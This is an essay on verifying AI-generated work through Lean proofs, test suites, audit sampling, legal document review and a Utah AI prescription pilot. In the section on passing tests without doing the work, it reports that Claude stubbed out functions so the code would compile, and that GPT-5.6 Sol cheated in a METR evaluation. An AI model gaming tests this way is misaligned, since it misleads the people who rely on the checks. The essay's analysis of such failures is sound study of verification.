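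The kernel doesn't check whether the theorem is the one that people wanted. In Lean, 3 − 5 equals 0 if both are natural numbers, because natural numbers can't be negative. A formula that is correct on paper can therefore mean something else in Lean, which will accept a proof of the wrong claim. A theorem can also be trivially true. If its conditions contradict each other, nothing satisfies them and any conclusion follows.

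Someone who knows the subject has to read the formal statement and the definitions it uses. This is still expert review, but the statement is usually far shorter than the proof. The reviewer should also check for extra axioms and for unfinished steps, which authors can mark with a placeholder. Lean can list both on request.

A Lean proof may not verify the paper that comes with it. In September 2026, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations for flowing fluids, together with a Lean proof. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written one. Hansen thinks the Lean code solves the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. If Hansen is right, the problem is solved, but the Lean check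 is not evidence that the written proof is correct.

Lean doesn't check whether a result is new, either. In 2025, an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems, replied that "open" there means only that he doesn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found solutions in published papers that he had missed. Valid Lean proofs of all ten results would not have revealed the mistake.

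### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts, mostly by an unreleased model, on 372 groups of related results. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they came from a test in which OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI claimed to have fully solved 63% of the 372 problems and special cases of another 27%. About 42% of the results had a complete Lean proof. OpenAI warned that some of the others might contain errors.

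Within a day of releasing 722 manuscripts, OpenAI withdrew three because of a sign error. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), the error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 others. Accounts differ on who found the problems. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI credits an internal audit, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), citing *Scientific American*, says that outside experts detected the error behind the withdrawals.

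Nobody had read all 722 manuscripts, so the three withdrawals do not imply an error rate of 0.4%. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 in his own field, number theory. He thought seven were relevant and found only one with a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be right or fixable, but some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is mainly worried about the results without Lean proofs.

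Even the Lean proofs need some human checking. On 10 October, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. Checking this should take a specialist much less time than reading the proofs, so it would be a good use of the first few hours mathematicians spend on the release.

The manuscripts without Lean proofs may take years to check. One of the release's best-known results is a proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a central problem in geometry. Dongryul Kim, a number theorist, says the result has simplified his work. But in late November the proof had still not passed verification, according to 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), which relays a *Financial Times* report. Kim doesn't know whether anyone understands it. If he builds on the result anyway, the chain of people relying on one another that Hardwig described will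 end with a model.

In May, OpenAI published an AI-generated disproof of a conjecture by Erdős about how often the same distance can occur among a set of points, according to the company's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. A GitHub user, plby, has since published a Lean proof of the counterexample in *Erdos90*. The ten results that OpenAI released in August all came with Lean proofs, according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*.

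Sutherland also wants OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems that its model failed to solve. These failures are irrelevant to whether a result with a Lean proof and a correct formal statement is true, because the proof can be checked on its own. Most other success stories are less convincing when the number of failures is unreported.

For the results without Lean proofs, the number of problems the model failed to solve matters a lot. Suppose it wrongly claims a proof for just 2% of the problems it can't solve. With 4,000 problems, that would produce about 74 false claims among the 372. If all the results with Lean proofs are correct, the false claims would make up about a third of the rest. The 2% is hypothetical, but it shows that a model with a low rate of false claims can still produce many bad proofs if it attempts enough problems.

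Readers might use another language model to separate good proofs from bad ones. Melissa Lee of Monash University tried this with GPT-5.6 Sol, as she describes in Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026). The model's output described at least one of the prominent results as "a serious hallucination". That verdict may be right, but nobody knows how often such verdicts are wrong, so they can't replace a Lean proof.

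Outsiders can't check a proof they can't see. In late October, OpenAI announced that its model had proved part of another famous problem, the existence of Yang–Mills theory. Hindustan Times reports that the company was keeping the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists decided what to do with it.

### Half a million lines in 11 days

Programmers rarely write formal proofs and mostly use tests, which run a program on particular inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. A test suite is a weaker check than a Lean proof because it covers only the cases that somebody thought of. But it can justify trusting a surprising amount of unread code, as *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes.

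Bun is a tool for running JavaScript programs, and people download it over 22 million times a month. Its creator, Sumner, wanted to move it from the programming language Zig to Rust. Programmers manage memory by hand in Zig, and their mistakes were causing leaks and crashes. Rust's compiler, which turns code into something a computer can run, rejects many of these mistakes. Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig, and Sumner estimates that three engineers would have needed about a year to rewrite them. In May 2026, up to 64 copies of Claude did it in 11 days while he supervised. This would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's list prices.

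The copies of Claude first translated 1,448 files, then worked through about 16,000 compiler errors, and finally fixed the code until the tests passed. Bun's tests were written in a third language, TypeScript, so they could run on both the old and new versions. On Linux there were 60,624 tests, which made almost 1.4 million comparisons. They checked for memory leaks, ran Bun with other popular tools, and stressed it by starting some 10,000 processes or using up all the machine's network connections. Sumner merged the new code only when every test passed on all six platforms. He reports that nobody skipped or deleted any tests, and that he made sure they were really running.

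By 8 July, less than two months later, people had found 19 regressions, which are things that worked in the old version but broke in the new one. Sumner says his team has fixed them all. In one case, a placeholder value that Claude had left in the code cut the number of file names Bun could handle from 8.4 million to about 270,000, and some real projects needed more. In another, an instruction ran in the version that developers use for debugging but was missing from the version that users get. The team also set up a program that feeds unusual inputs to Bun around the clock, which has led to about 15 proposed fixes.

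This is a good result for a change of a million lines, especially as the new version also fixes 128 bugs from the old one. But Sumner, who reported it, has an interest in its success, since he works for Anthropic, which makes Claude and owns Bun. Outsiders can check some of his claims. For example, Willison (2026) examined his own copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and found convincing evidence that it already contained the new Bun, as Sumner had claimed. But nobody can check how many regressions users haven't noticed yet.

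Besides the tests, two further copies of Claude reviewed each change. They saw only the change, not the reasoning behind it, and were told to assume it was wrong. They caught several mistakes that the compiler had accepted, including one that would have made the program release the same piece of memory twice. Sumner, who knew the program best, also spot-checked much of the code himself by comparing it with the original.

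It was also unusually easy to check, because the old version already defined the right behaviour. Similarly, a firm that moves its accounts to new software can run both systems on last year's transactions and compare the results. But a lawyer who drafts a new will has no earlier version that it should match.

### Passing the test without doing the work

Early in the port, Sumner asked Claude to get all the parts of the program to compile. Claude did this partly by replacing the functions that caused errors with stubs, which compile but don't do the function's job. Sumner then told the reviewing copies to reject any workaround that needed a long comment to justify it, and the problem went away within hours.

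Sumner was watching closely and could run the test suite afterwards. The risk is greater when passing the tests is the only evidence that the work is good. METR ran into this problem in June 2026, when GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in its evaluation. Suppose a client orders a program that calculates tax and tests it on 20 households. A program that stores the 20 answers will pass but be useless for any other household. This trick doesn't work in Lean, because the proof has to cover every case in the statement.

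Tests can also be wrong. OpenAI's audits in 2026 found faulty tests in coding benchmarks that researchers had used to compare models. Wrongly rejected and wrongly accepted programs can partly cancel out in a model's score, but the wrongly accepted ones can still be dangerous to users. Suppose a model writes 100 programs and 60 are correct. If the tests reject 10 of the correct programs and accept 5 of the 40 bad ones, the model scores 55%, close to the true 60%. But 5 of the 55 accepted programs, or about 9%, are bad. A researcher comparing models might tolerate this, but it is too many for someone who uses every accepted program without review.

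Some precautions take fairly little effort. Someone other than the model can write the tests and keep some of them secret until the work is finished. Programmers can also use mutation testing, which means putting deliberate faults into a working program and counting how many the tests detect. Planted errors can measure a reviewer's detection rate in the same way.

### How much of a legal brief a program can check

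Most professional documents contain some claims that a program can check exactly. It can look up whether a cited case exists, recalculate a deadline or confirm that a company's books balance. These checks cost almost nothing, so they are worth running on every document, but they prove very little. If a bookkeeper records a $5,000 repair as an equipment purchase, the books will still balance, even though the company's reported costs for the year will be too low and its profit too high.

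*Neuro-Symbolic Verification of LLM Outputs for Data-Sensitive Domains* (Sigloch and Benzmüller, 2026) describes a system that checks reports on damaged medical devices. The system compares dates, serial numbers and other fixed items directly with the source documents. Free text cannot be compared this way, so the system calculates how similar each statement is in meaning to the sources. It detected over 83% of the invented fixed items and 72% of the invented statements. A similarity score is a weak basis for trust, because very similar sentences can contradict each other, as do "the device had a fault before delivery" and "the device had no fault before delivery".

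Omissions are even harder for a program to detect. Williams cites a New York judge who says that AI-generated filings often omit rulings that bind the court. But a program can check for omissions that somebody anticipated. Sigloch and Benzmüller's system does not draft a description of the damage until it has enough information about the device or the incident. If the input contains a safety-critical term, the system also requires a risk category. A law firm could similarly use a program to check that every will names an executor, but the program would not detect that a particular client's family needs an unusual clause.

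The hardest common check in legal work is whether a real case supports the argument that cites it. A program can estimate this, usually with another language model, but one that finds most of the errors may also flag many correct citations. Suppose 50 of 1,000 citations misdescribe a real case, and a program flags 80% of those and 10% of the correct ones. It will flag 40 bad citations and 95 good ones, and miss 10 bad ones. A lawyer who reads only the 135 flagged cases saves most of her time and can still catch up to 40 of the 50 errors. But if the firm let the program delete every citation it flagged, the firm would lose 95 good citations along with the 40 bad ones.

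## How auditors rely on work they have not fully checked

No program can tell for certain whether a contract protects a client or whether a company has stated its profit fairly, and experts rarely have time to check every detail. Financial auditors have dealt with this problem for generations. They examine only a small share of a company's transactions, which may number in the millions, before giving an opinion on its accounts.

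Many countries base their rules on the International Standards on Auditing (ISAs), which the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) issues. Auditors of companies listed in the US follow the standards of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), the US audit regulator. The two sets are similar on the points that matter here:

| Subject | International standard | US standard |
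|---|---|---|
| Audit evidence | ISA 500 | AS 1105 |
| Tests of a company's controls | ISA 330 | AS 2301 |
| Sampling | ISA 530 | AS 2315 |
| Work of outside specialists | ISA 620 | AS 1210 |

In August 2026, IAASB (2026) proposed revisions to ISA 330 and ISA 500, partly because of new technology. The final versions are due in late 2027, so the existing standards still apply.

### What counts as enough evidence

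ISA 500 requires auditors to obtain evidence that is sufficient in quantity and appropriate, meaning relevant and reliable. Quantity can't make up for poor quality. A thousand invoices that a company printed itself are weak evidence that its customers owe it money, whereas letters from a few dozen of those customers confirming their debts are fairly good evidence. Auditors generally give more weight to evidence that comes from outside the company or that they obtained directly.

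Auditors also decide in advance which errors matter. An error is material if it could reasonably be expected to influence people who rely on the accounts. Auditors often start with 5% of pre-tax profit, so they might set the limit at $500,000 for a company that earns $10 million before tax. A firm that samples AI-drafted contracts similarly has to decide which errors count as serious before anyone starts reading.

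Auditors test a company's own controls so that they can examine fewer transactions. Suppose a company requires a manager to approve every payment above $10,000. An auditor can select some payments and look for the manager's signature, but the signature shows only that somebody signed. She can also repeat the check herself, which is called re-performance, by comparing the invoice with the order and the delivery note. Looking for signatures would not have caught the failure of the partners in Chicago who approved a brief with invented cases, but re-performing their review would have.

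However good the controls are, ISA 330 still requires some direct testing of every material type of transaction or balance.

Auditors also rely on specialists, for example to value a mine or a pension scheme. Under ISA 620, they must consider whether the specialist is competent and objective, learn enough about the field to judge whether the work is adequate, and examine its main assumptions and methods. They must also check important source data, because a competent actuary will still get the wrong answer if the company gives her the wrong number of employees. The auditor remains solely responsible for the opinion.

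ISA 620's conditions for relying on a specialist apply fairly well to a language model, even though the standard defines a specialist as a person or an organisation, which excludes a model. A law firm could ask how a model has performed on similar contracts, whether the evidence comes from the vendor, and whether the client's facts were right. It would have more trouble examining the model's method.

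These kinds of evidence work together, and a standard formula shows how:

audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

Inherent risk is the chance that a material error arises, control risk is the chance that the company's controls miss it, and detection risk is the chance that the auditor's tests miss it too. The overall risk is the product of the three, so if the first two are 50% and 40%, the auditor can keep the overall risk at 5% with tests that miss a quarter of such errors. Auditors mostly use this formula as a guide to their judgement, since nobody can measure the first two numbers precisely.

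### What a clean sample proves

ISA 530 allows auditors to use either judgement or statistics to decide how large a sample should be. The statistics are simple when the sample contains no errors. Suppose lawyers read n randomly chosen tenancy agreements from an AI system and find nothing seriously wrong. If the true error rate is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the error rate at which the chance falls to 5%:

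(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

The bound is higher if the lawyers find errors:

| Agreements read | No errors | 1 error | 3 errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 4.7% | 7.6% |
| 250 | 1.2% | 1.9% | 3.1% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.5% | 0.8% |

A clean sample of 100 means that if more than 3% of the agreements were bad, the lawyers would have had at least a 95% chance of seeing a bad one. The 3% is not an estimate of how many agreements are bad.

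Lawyers who find no errors in a sample may have missed some. If they detect only a share d of the errors in what they read, the upper bound on the error rate becomes 3/(n × d), where n is the sample size. A clean sample of 250 then shows that the error rate is probably below 2% if the detection rate is 60%, or below 4% if it is 30%. A firm that samples AI work should therefore give its reviewers more time than in an ordinary review, and plant errors to measure their detection rate.

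If a serious error costs a firm $10,000 and reviewing a contract costs $100, routine review breaks even when the lawyers find a serious error in 1% of contracts. If they reviewed a random sample of 300 contracts and found no serious errors, the firm could be 95% confident that they would find serious errors in fewer than 1% of all its contracts. Reviewing the sample would cost $30,000, which is a lot for a firm that drafts 500 contracts a year and very little for one that drafts 50,000.

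Auditors often accept small samples. For a control that operates many times a day, they may test only 25 instances, even though a clean result is compatible with a failure rate of up to 11%. This can be enough because they also have other evidence, such as letters from customers and direct tests of large balances. A client who relies on a sample alone needs a much larger one.

### Why the sample must be random

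The 3/n rule assumes that every item had an equal chance of selection. If lawyers pick agreements that look typical, they will probably leave out the long and unusual ones, where errors may be most common. To draw a random sample, the firm needs a complete list of the agreements and a random number generator.

National Law Review's *What Directors Should be Asking About the Audit and the Auditors Now* reports that the PCAOB reviews 50 to 60 audits a year at each of the largest firms, and chooses them by risk rather than at random. This helps it find bad audits, but investors can't use the results to estimate how common bad audits are. In the UK, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC) inspected 116 audits and found that 79% needed no more than limited improvements, according to CPIA's *Audit quality remains strong in 2026* (2026). The FRC also directs its inspections towards risk, so the typical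 audit may be better than these results suggest.

A firm also has to accept the result of the sample it drew. Suppose 3% of its agreements are bad. A sample of 100 has about a 5% chance of containing none of them. If the firm corrects only the errors it finds and keeps drawing new samples, it has a nearly 40% chance of getting at least one clean sample in ten. Similarly, ISA 530 allows auditors to dismiss an error as an anomaly only in extremely rare circumstances and after further work.

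### Rare, serious errors

A random sample of all items provides very little information about a small group where mistakes would be disastrous. Suppose a firm drafts 10,000 contracts, of which 200 concern property worth more than $1 million. A random sample of 250 will contain about five of these. If all five are fine, the error rate among the valuable contracts could still be as high as 45%. The firm should sample the valuable contracts separately or have a lawyer read all 200.

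The kind of error also matters. A clean sample of 1,000 prescriptions is reassuring about ordinary mistakes, but if one prescription in 10,000 contains a fatal dose, the sample has a 90% chance of including no fatal doses. Showing that fatal doses are rarer than that would take about 30,000 clean prescriptions. For such errors, it is more practical to check every dose with a program or to test the system on difficult cases chosen to provoke the error.

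Because errors in larger items can matter more, auditors examine all the largest items and often sample individual dollars instead of documents. In this method, called monetary unit sampling, every dollar in the accounts has the same chance of selection, so an auditor is 100 times as likely to examine a $100,000 invoice as a $1,000 one. If a company reports that customers owe it $10 million and the auditor can tolerate an overstatement of $300,000, or 3%, the 3/n rule gives a sample of about 100.

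This method finds overstatements but not omissions, because a debt that nobody recorded has no dollars to select. To find omissions, auditors start outside the accounts. They might sample payments the company made after the year ended and check whether it had recorded the debts those payments settled. Lawyers could test AI-drafted wills the same way, by taking facts from interview notes, such as a child from an earlier marriage, and checking whether the will deals with them. This would not reveal facts that the client never mentioned.

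### Why a new model restarts the count

A sample gives auditors evidence about the process that produced it, and that evidence may no longer apply once the process changes. Under ISA 330, auditors who rely on a control generally need to test it only once every three audits, but they must test it again if it has changed in a relevant way. US standards let auditors rely on an old test of a fully automated control if they confirm that the program has not changed.

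These rules exist because ordinary software treats identical inputs identically. A language model may not, so one successful test tells an auditor far less about it than about a payroll program, even if the model hasn't changed. And if the vendor replaces the model, a thousand clean agreements from the old version don't count towards the n in the new version's 3/n.

Frequent updates therefore limit what a firm can prove by sampling. If a firm reads 50 agreements a month and its vendor changes the model every two months, it can read at most 100 from one version, and its upper bound cannot fall below 3%. To reach 0.3%, it would have to read 500 a month or persuade the vendor to keep the old version available longer. Changes to the firm's own instructions to the model can have the same effect.

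Firms also need to know when a change occurred. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes a hypothetical bank whose chatbot recommends an unsuitable mortgage. Months later, the bank needs to know which model and instructions were in use that day, but the records are scattered across logs, configuration files and emails. The paper proposes a single time-stamped record that is hard to alter secretly. Without a similar record, a firm couldn't tell which of its samples were still valid after a change.

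### Documents that no lawyer reads

Courts in the US and England already accept sampling in place of full review when each side in a lawsuit searches for relevant documents, which may involve millions of emails. In technology-assisted review, also called predictive coding, lawyers label some of the documents, software learns from the labels and ranks the rest, and nobody reads most of those ranked lowest.

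Lawyers estimate what the software missed by reading a random sample of the documents it discarded. Suppose the software selects 100,000 documents from a million, and 80,000 of those are relevant. Lawyers then read 2,400 of the 900,000 discarded documents and find that 24, or 1%, are relevant. This suggests that the software missed about 9,000 relevant documents. Its recall, the share of all relevant documents that it found, is therefore about 80,000 / 89,000, or 90%.

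A low percentage of relevant documents in the discard pile can be misleading, so the court also needs to know the recall, which is the share of all relevant documents that the software found. If the software had found only 5,000 relevant documents, the same 1% would mean that it had missed nearly two thirds of the total.

The leading American decision is *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe* (2012), a sex discrimination case involving about three million emails. Judge Andrew Peck approved a plan in which lawyers would label a random sample of 2,399 documents, correct the software's choices over seven rounds, and then read 2,399 random documents from those the software had rejected. The other side could see how the lawyers had labelled the training documents, except privileged ones. Even if the final sample contained nothing relevant, three million rejected documents could include up to about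 3,750 relevant ones.

In *Rio Tinto v. Vale* (2015), Judge Peck wrote that courts by then routinely permitted technology-assisted review, and he warned against holding it to a higher standard than keyword searches or manual review. In *Hyles v. New York City* (2016), he declined to force a party to use it.

The protocol in the *Broiler Chicken* antitrust litigation (2018) is a good model for testing other AI work. It required an expert to label a sample of 3,000 documents without knowing what the software or the earlier reviewers had decided. The sample included 2,000 documents that no person had reviewed. The protocol described a recall of roughly 70–80% as consistent with an adequate review, though not proof of one.

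In England, *Pyrrho Investments v MWB Property* (2016) was the first judgment to approve predictive coding. Both sides had agreed to use it on about three million documents, and Master Matthews found no evidence that it was less accurate than the alternatives. A manual search would have cost several million pounds. Later that year, in *Brown v BCA Trading*, the court approved the method over one side's objection, largely because it was cheaper.

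In *Triumph Controls v Primus* (2018), the claimants used software to rank their documents without telling the other side, and left about 220,000 unread after finding few relevant ones in a small sample. The English judge was not satisfied, because the claimants had not explained how they had trained the software or taken the sample, and no senior lawyer who knew the case had supervised the process. He ordered a further manual search of a larger sample.

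Courts accept the method partly because human review is also unreliable. In a 1985 study by Blair and Maron, lawyers believed their searches had found 75% of the relevant documents, but they had found about 20%. Litigation can also tolerate a higher error rate than medicine. Missing a fifth of dangerous drug interactions would be unacceptable, but missing a fifth of the relevant emails may not affect the result of a case, especially if many of them repeat each other.

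Williams also points out that lawyers in document review sample from a fixed set, the same documents the court cares about, while a model that drafts contracts on request keeps producing new ones. A sample of last month's contracts is therefore evidence about next month's only if the requests and the model stay similar. A firm can sometimes avoid this problem by producing a whole batch, such as 5,000 lease renewals, and sampling it before sending any out. The result then applies to that batch, though it doesn't show that any particular lease is sound.

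### What audit regulators say about AI

Auditors now use AI in their own work. The FRC's *Thematic Review* (June 2025) describes how the six largest UK audit firms (BDO, Deloitte, EY, Forvis Mazars, KPMG and PwC) approve automated tools, including some that use AI. All six tested tools before release, and most repeated the process only after a tool changed. One firm also required it at least every three years. The firms generally relied on the people in charge of each tool to notice when a change required a new test.

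None of the six firms formally measured how the tools affected audit quality. They mainly counted how many teams used the more popular tools, and typically did so to manage software licences. A widely used tool may be good or merely convenient, so these counts are even weaker evidence than the stand-in measures that medical researchers use. The firms' answers date from 2024, when they used generative AI mostly for chatbots and similar aids, and some may have started measuring the effect on quality since.

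In March 2026, the FRC published what it described as the first guidance from any audit regulator on generative AI and AI agents. *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026) says that less extensive review may be appropriate if a tool consistently does well in tests and staff know how to use it. Firms should test the tool on ordinary, unusual and deliberately difficult cases, and may need to test it again after an update. While a tool is on limited release, audit teams often carry out the normal procedure in full alongside it.

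Two hypothetical examples in the guidance show that much depends on how a model is used. In the first, a model summarises board minutes, and the auditor still has to read the minutes herself. The firm considered a more elaborate system that might have made this unnecessary, but doubted that current models were consistent enough.

In the second example, a model searches a company's sales contracts for signs of risk, such as refunds or payments that depend on later events. Software uses these signs to score each contract, and auditors test every contract that scores above a threshold. By default, nobody checks the model's assessments of individual contracts. The firm relies on its earlier tests, the model's flags on uncertain cases, and the auditors' general sense of whether the results fit the company.

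The second example does depart from sign-off, but its procedure omits a random sample of the low-scoring contracts. Auditors test the high-scoring contracts and watch for signs of trouble in the rest, though other audit work may cover some of those. A random sample, like the litigators' sample of discarded emails, would show directly how many risky contracts the model had missed.

The guidance also leaves the acceptable number of errors to each firm's judgement. This is understandable, since an error matters less in a summary that an auditor will check than in one she will rely on without checking. The guidance allows a firm to accept more errors from an AI tool if the audit as a whole becomes safer, for instance because the tool covers every contract instead of 50. But a firm that doesn't measure audit quality will struggle to show that its audits have become safer.

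The American regulator, the PCAOB, has said less. According to CalCPA, its recent amendments on technology-assisted analysis require auditors to investigate the items their software identifies, but do not specifically cover AI. In November 2025, Christina Ho, then a PCAOB member, said the regulator had fallen behind and firms needed guidance on validating models, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Member Urges Agency to Catch Up on AI Advances* (2025). In May 2026, auditors and investors were still urging the board to make AI a priority, according to Bloomberg Law's *Audit Board Pressed to Redesign Oversight for AI, Fraud Risks* (2026).

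More than 240 people took part in discussions on the subject by the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) in late 2025. They found it difficult in practice to decide whether a tool is fit for its purpose and to monitor it afterwards, according to IAASB (2026). The first of four guides came out in November 2026. According to Grant Thornton Malta's *AI And Technology In Audit* (2026), the guides add no new requirements, and the one on monitoring tools after release is due in 2027.

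### Can AI audit itself?

Hom, an internal auditor, doubts that generative AI is ready to run an entire audit. Germer (2026), in *The $290,000 proof that AI cannot audit itself*, points to recent failures by large firms to control hallucinations. But these failures are a poor argument against machine checking in general, because a program that looked up each source would have caught many of the errors in the consultants' reports.

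Ho now works for Oath CPAs, an audit firm built around AI, and takes the opposite view. In The Daily Upside's *Christina Ho Has Questions About Your Audit Bill*, she says the firm wants "machine checking machine", with a human accountable for the opinion. Oath tests every transaction instead of a sample and charges 25% less than traditional firms. Ho has a business interest in this argument, but she names hallucinations and automation bias as her biggest concerns.

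The argument for testing everything is strong when errors are rare. Suppose 100 of a company's 100,000 payments are wrong. A random sample of 250 has only a 22% chance of including one of them. Software that checks every payment and detects 70% of the errors will find 70. If it also flags 1% of the correct payments, accountants will have about 1,070 to review, which is manageable.

It is hard to know that the software detects 70% and not 20%. Asking the model doesn't help, because its assurance is like a manager's assurance that the accounts are right, and auditors don't accept that on its own. The FRC's guidance suggests having a second model review the first one's work, but if both read the same forged invoice, they may both accept it. Comparing each payment with records obtained directly from the bank provides much better evidence, even if a program does it with no person involved.

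The claim that AI cannot audit itself is therefore true of a model that only rereads its own work, but it is too broad if it also covers AI checks that use independent evidence. Someone still has to measure how well those checks work, for instance by planting known errors in a copy of the company's records.

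## Pilots that withdraw expert review in stages

A firm can withdraw expert review in stages. It can begin by requiring expert sign-off on every item, move to retrospective review if its experts find few errors, and later check only samples. Each stage produces evidence about whether the next one is safe, and the firm can go back a stage if the results get worse.

Utah is trying this with prescriptions. The law normally reserves prescribing for licensed professionals, but the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can temporarily waive such rules for a company while monitoring the results. In January, the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) presented Doctronic as the first company whose AI could legally renew routine prescriptions. In October, a second company, Nolla Health, began using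 AI to write new prescriptions for acne.

### Doctronic's three phases

Doctronic runs a medical chatbot and a telehealth service. A patient with a chronic condition can ask the chatbot to renew her prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. She proves her identity and photographs her pill bottle, and the system looks her up in Surescripts, a database of medicines dispensed by pharmacies. It then asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines and changes in her health. It recommends a renewal if it finds no problem, and passes her to a physician if the case is complicated or her answers conflict. The system covers about 190 drugs. It is not allowed to start a new treatment, change an existing one or renew controlled substances.

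The terms are in Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 despite the word "draft" in the title. There are three phases:

- Phase one is sign-off. For the first 250 patients, a physician licensed in Utah reviews every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy.
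- Phase two is retrospective review. For the next 1,000 patients, the system sends renewals to the pharmacy itself, and physicians review every decision afterwards.
- Phase three consists mainly of spot checks. Physicians review 5–10% of renewals each month, and the company also analyses escalated cases every quarter.

Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, citing Politico, reports that physicians review the first 250 prescriptions in each class of medicine, but the agreement counts patients rather than prescriptions, and across all drugs together. The drug list has at least nine classes, so the reported rule would require physicians to review at least 2,250 prescriptions. The actual terms average little more than one patient per drug. Some patients renew several prescriptions, but physicians could still finish phase one without seeing any renewals of some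 drugs on the list.

The agreement also lists what the company must measure, such as how often physicians agree with the AI, but sets no threshold for moving to the next phase.

### The first five months

Before the pilot, Doctronic told the state that its AI's treatment plans had matched those of clinicians in 99.2% of 500 urgent-care cases. The figure comes from a study that both of the company's founders co-wrote. In the same study, the AI's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in only 81% of cases, so the diagnoses differed in about 95 cases but the treatment plans in only four. This may be harmless, since doctors treat many minor illnesses the same way, but it means the 99.2% would have been nearly as high even if many of the diagnoses had been wrong.

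The pilot's results look less impressive. According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the AI recommended renewing the prescription in 72% of cases during the first five months. The reviewing physician agreed with 91% of these recommendations and wanted more information, such as a lab result, for the other 9%. The AI escalated the remaining 28% to a physician, who considered 69% of these escalations justified and 31% overly cautious.

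The difference between 99.2% and 91% shows that a company's earlier figure can be a poor guide to a new use of its product. It doesn't show that the system got worse, because treating a new complaint and renewing an old prescription are different tasks.

For every 1,000 requests, the pilot's percentages imply roughly the following:

| | Physician would renew | Physician wants more information |
|---|---|---|
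| AI recommends renewal | 655 | 65 |
| AI escalates | 87 | 193 |

The table assumes that a physician who called an escalation overly cautious would have renewed the prescription. On that assumption, the AI and the physician agreed on 848 of 1,000 requests, or about 85%. A program that approved every request would have agreed with the physician on 742, because most requests are unproblematic. The 258 requests where the physician wanted more information are therefore a more useful test, and the AI would have renewed 65 of them, about a quarter.

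### Why another summary says 97%

Marginal Revolution's *Doc in a Box* (2026) reports that at least one of two physicians agreed with the AI's recommendation in 97% of cases. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* explains that when the first physician asked for more information, a second reviewed the case and usually thought a renewal was appropriate. Of the 65 renewals the first physician questioned, the second therefore approved about 43 and questioned about 22.

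The 97% is accurate, but it includes second opinions only on renewals the first physician had questioned, where they could raise the agreement rate but not lower it. Nobody reports a second opinion on the 655 renewals the first physician approved. Suppose second physicians had read all 720 recommended renewals and been as strict as the first. They would also have questioned 65, including the same 22. Both physicians would then have approved 612 of the 720, or 85%. The agreement rate can therefore be 97%, 91% or 85%, depending on whether a renewal needs approval from either physician, the first one or both.

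Some of those 65 cases probably did have a real problem. The second physicians upheld about a third of the objections, and they would have upheld only about 9% if the first physicians had objected at random.

Under the same assumption, two physicians would have agreed with each other on about 88% of the renewals. This fits a claim in the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI* slides that reviewers agree with the AI as often as they agree with each other. That is a reasonable defence of the AI, but it also means a single physician's opinion is an unreliable standard for judging it.

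The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, and their employer wanted to move on to phase two. They may have been honest, but each objection made that move harder to justify. The state has since begun an independent evaluation. Fierce Healthcare describes the sample as small. If it consisted of 250 requests, for example, the 91% would be based on about 180 recommended renewals, and the true share that such physicians would question could be between about 5% and 14%.

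### Agreement is not correctness

An agreement rate counts how often the system and an expert reach the same decision, whether or not it is correct. Let p again be the AI's error rate and d the physicians' detection rate, and let f now be the share of sound renewals that they question unnecessarily. They then agree with it in a share of cases equal to

(1 − p) × (1 − f) + p × (1 − d)

Very different systems can have an agreement rate of 91%:

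| AI's error rate | Errors that physicians question | Sound renewals that they question | Agreement | Errors left after sign-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | none to find | 9% | 91% | 0% |
| 5% | 80% | 5.3% | 91% | 1% |
| 18% | 50% | 0% | 91% | 9% |

These combinations are hypothetical. In the first, the state could drop review immediately and lose nothing. In the last, dropping review would double the rate of bad renewals, from 9% to 18%. The state can't tell from the agreement rate which combination it has.

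Physicians and the AI are especially likely to make the same mistake when they work from the same information. In the pilot, the physicians judged whether a renewal was appropriate given what the AI had gathered. Suppose a patient takes metformin for diabetes and doesn't know that her kidneys have got worse since her last appointment. Surescripts shows which drugs she collected but nothing about her kidneys. The AI recommends a renewal, and the physician reads the AI's notes and agrees. The case counts as a success, although a doctor with her medical record might have lowered the dose or stopped the drug.

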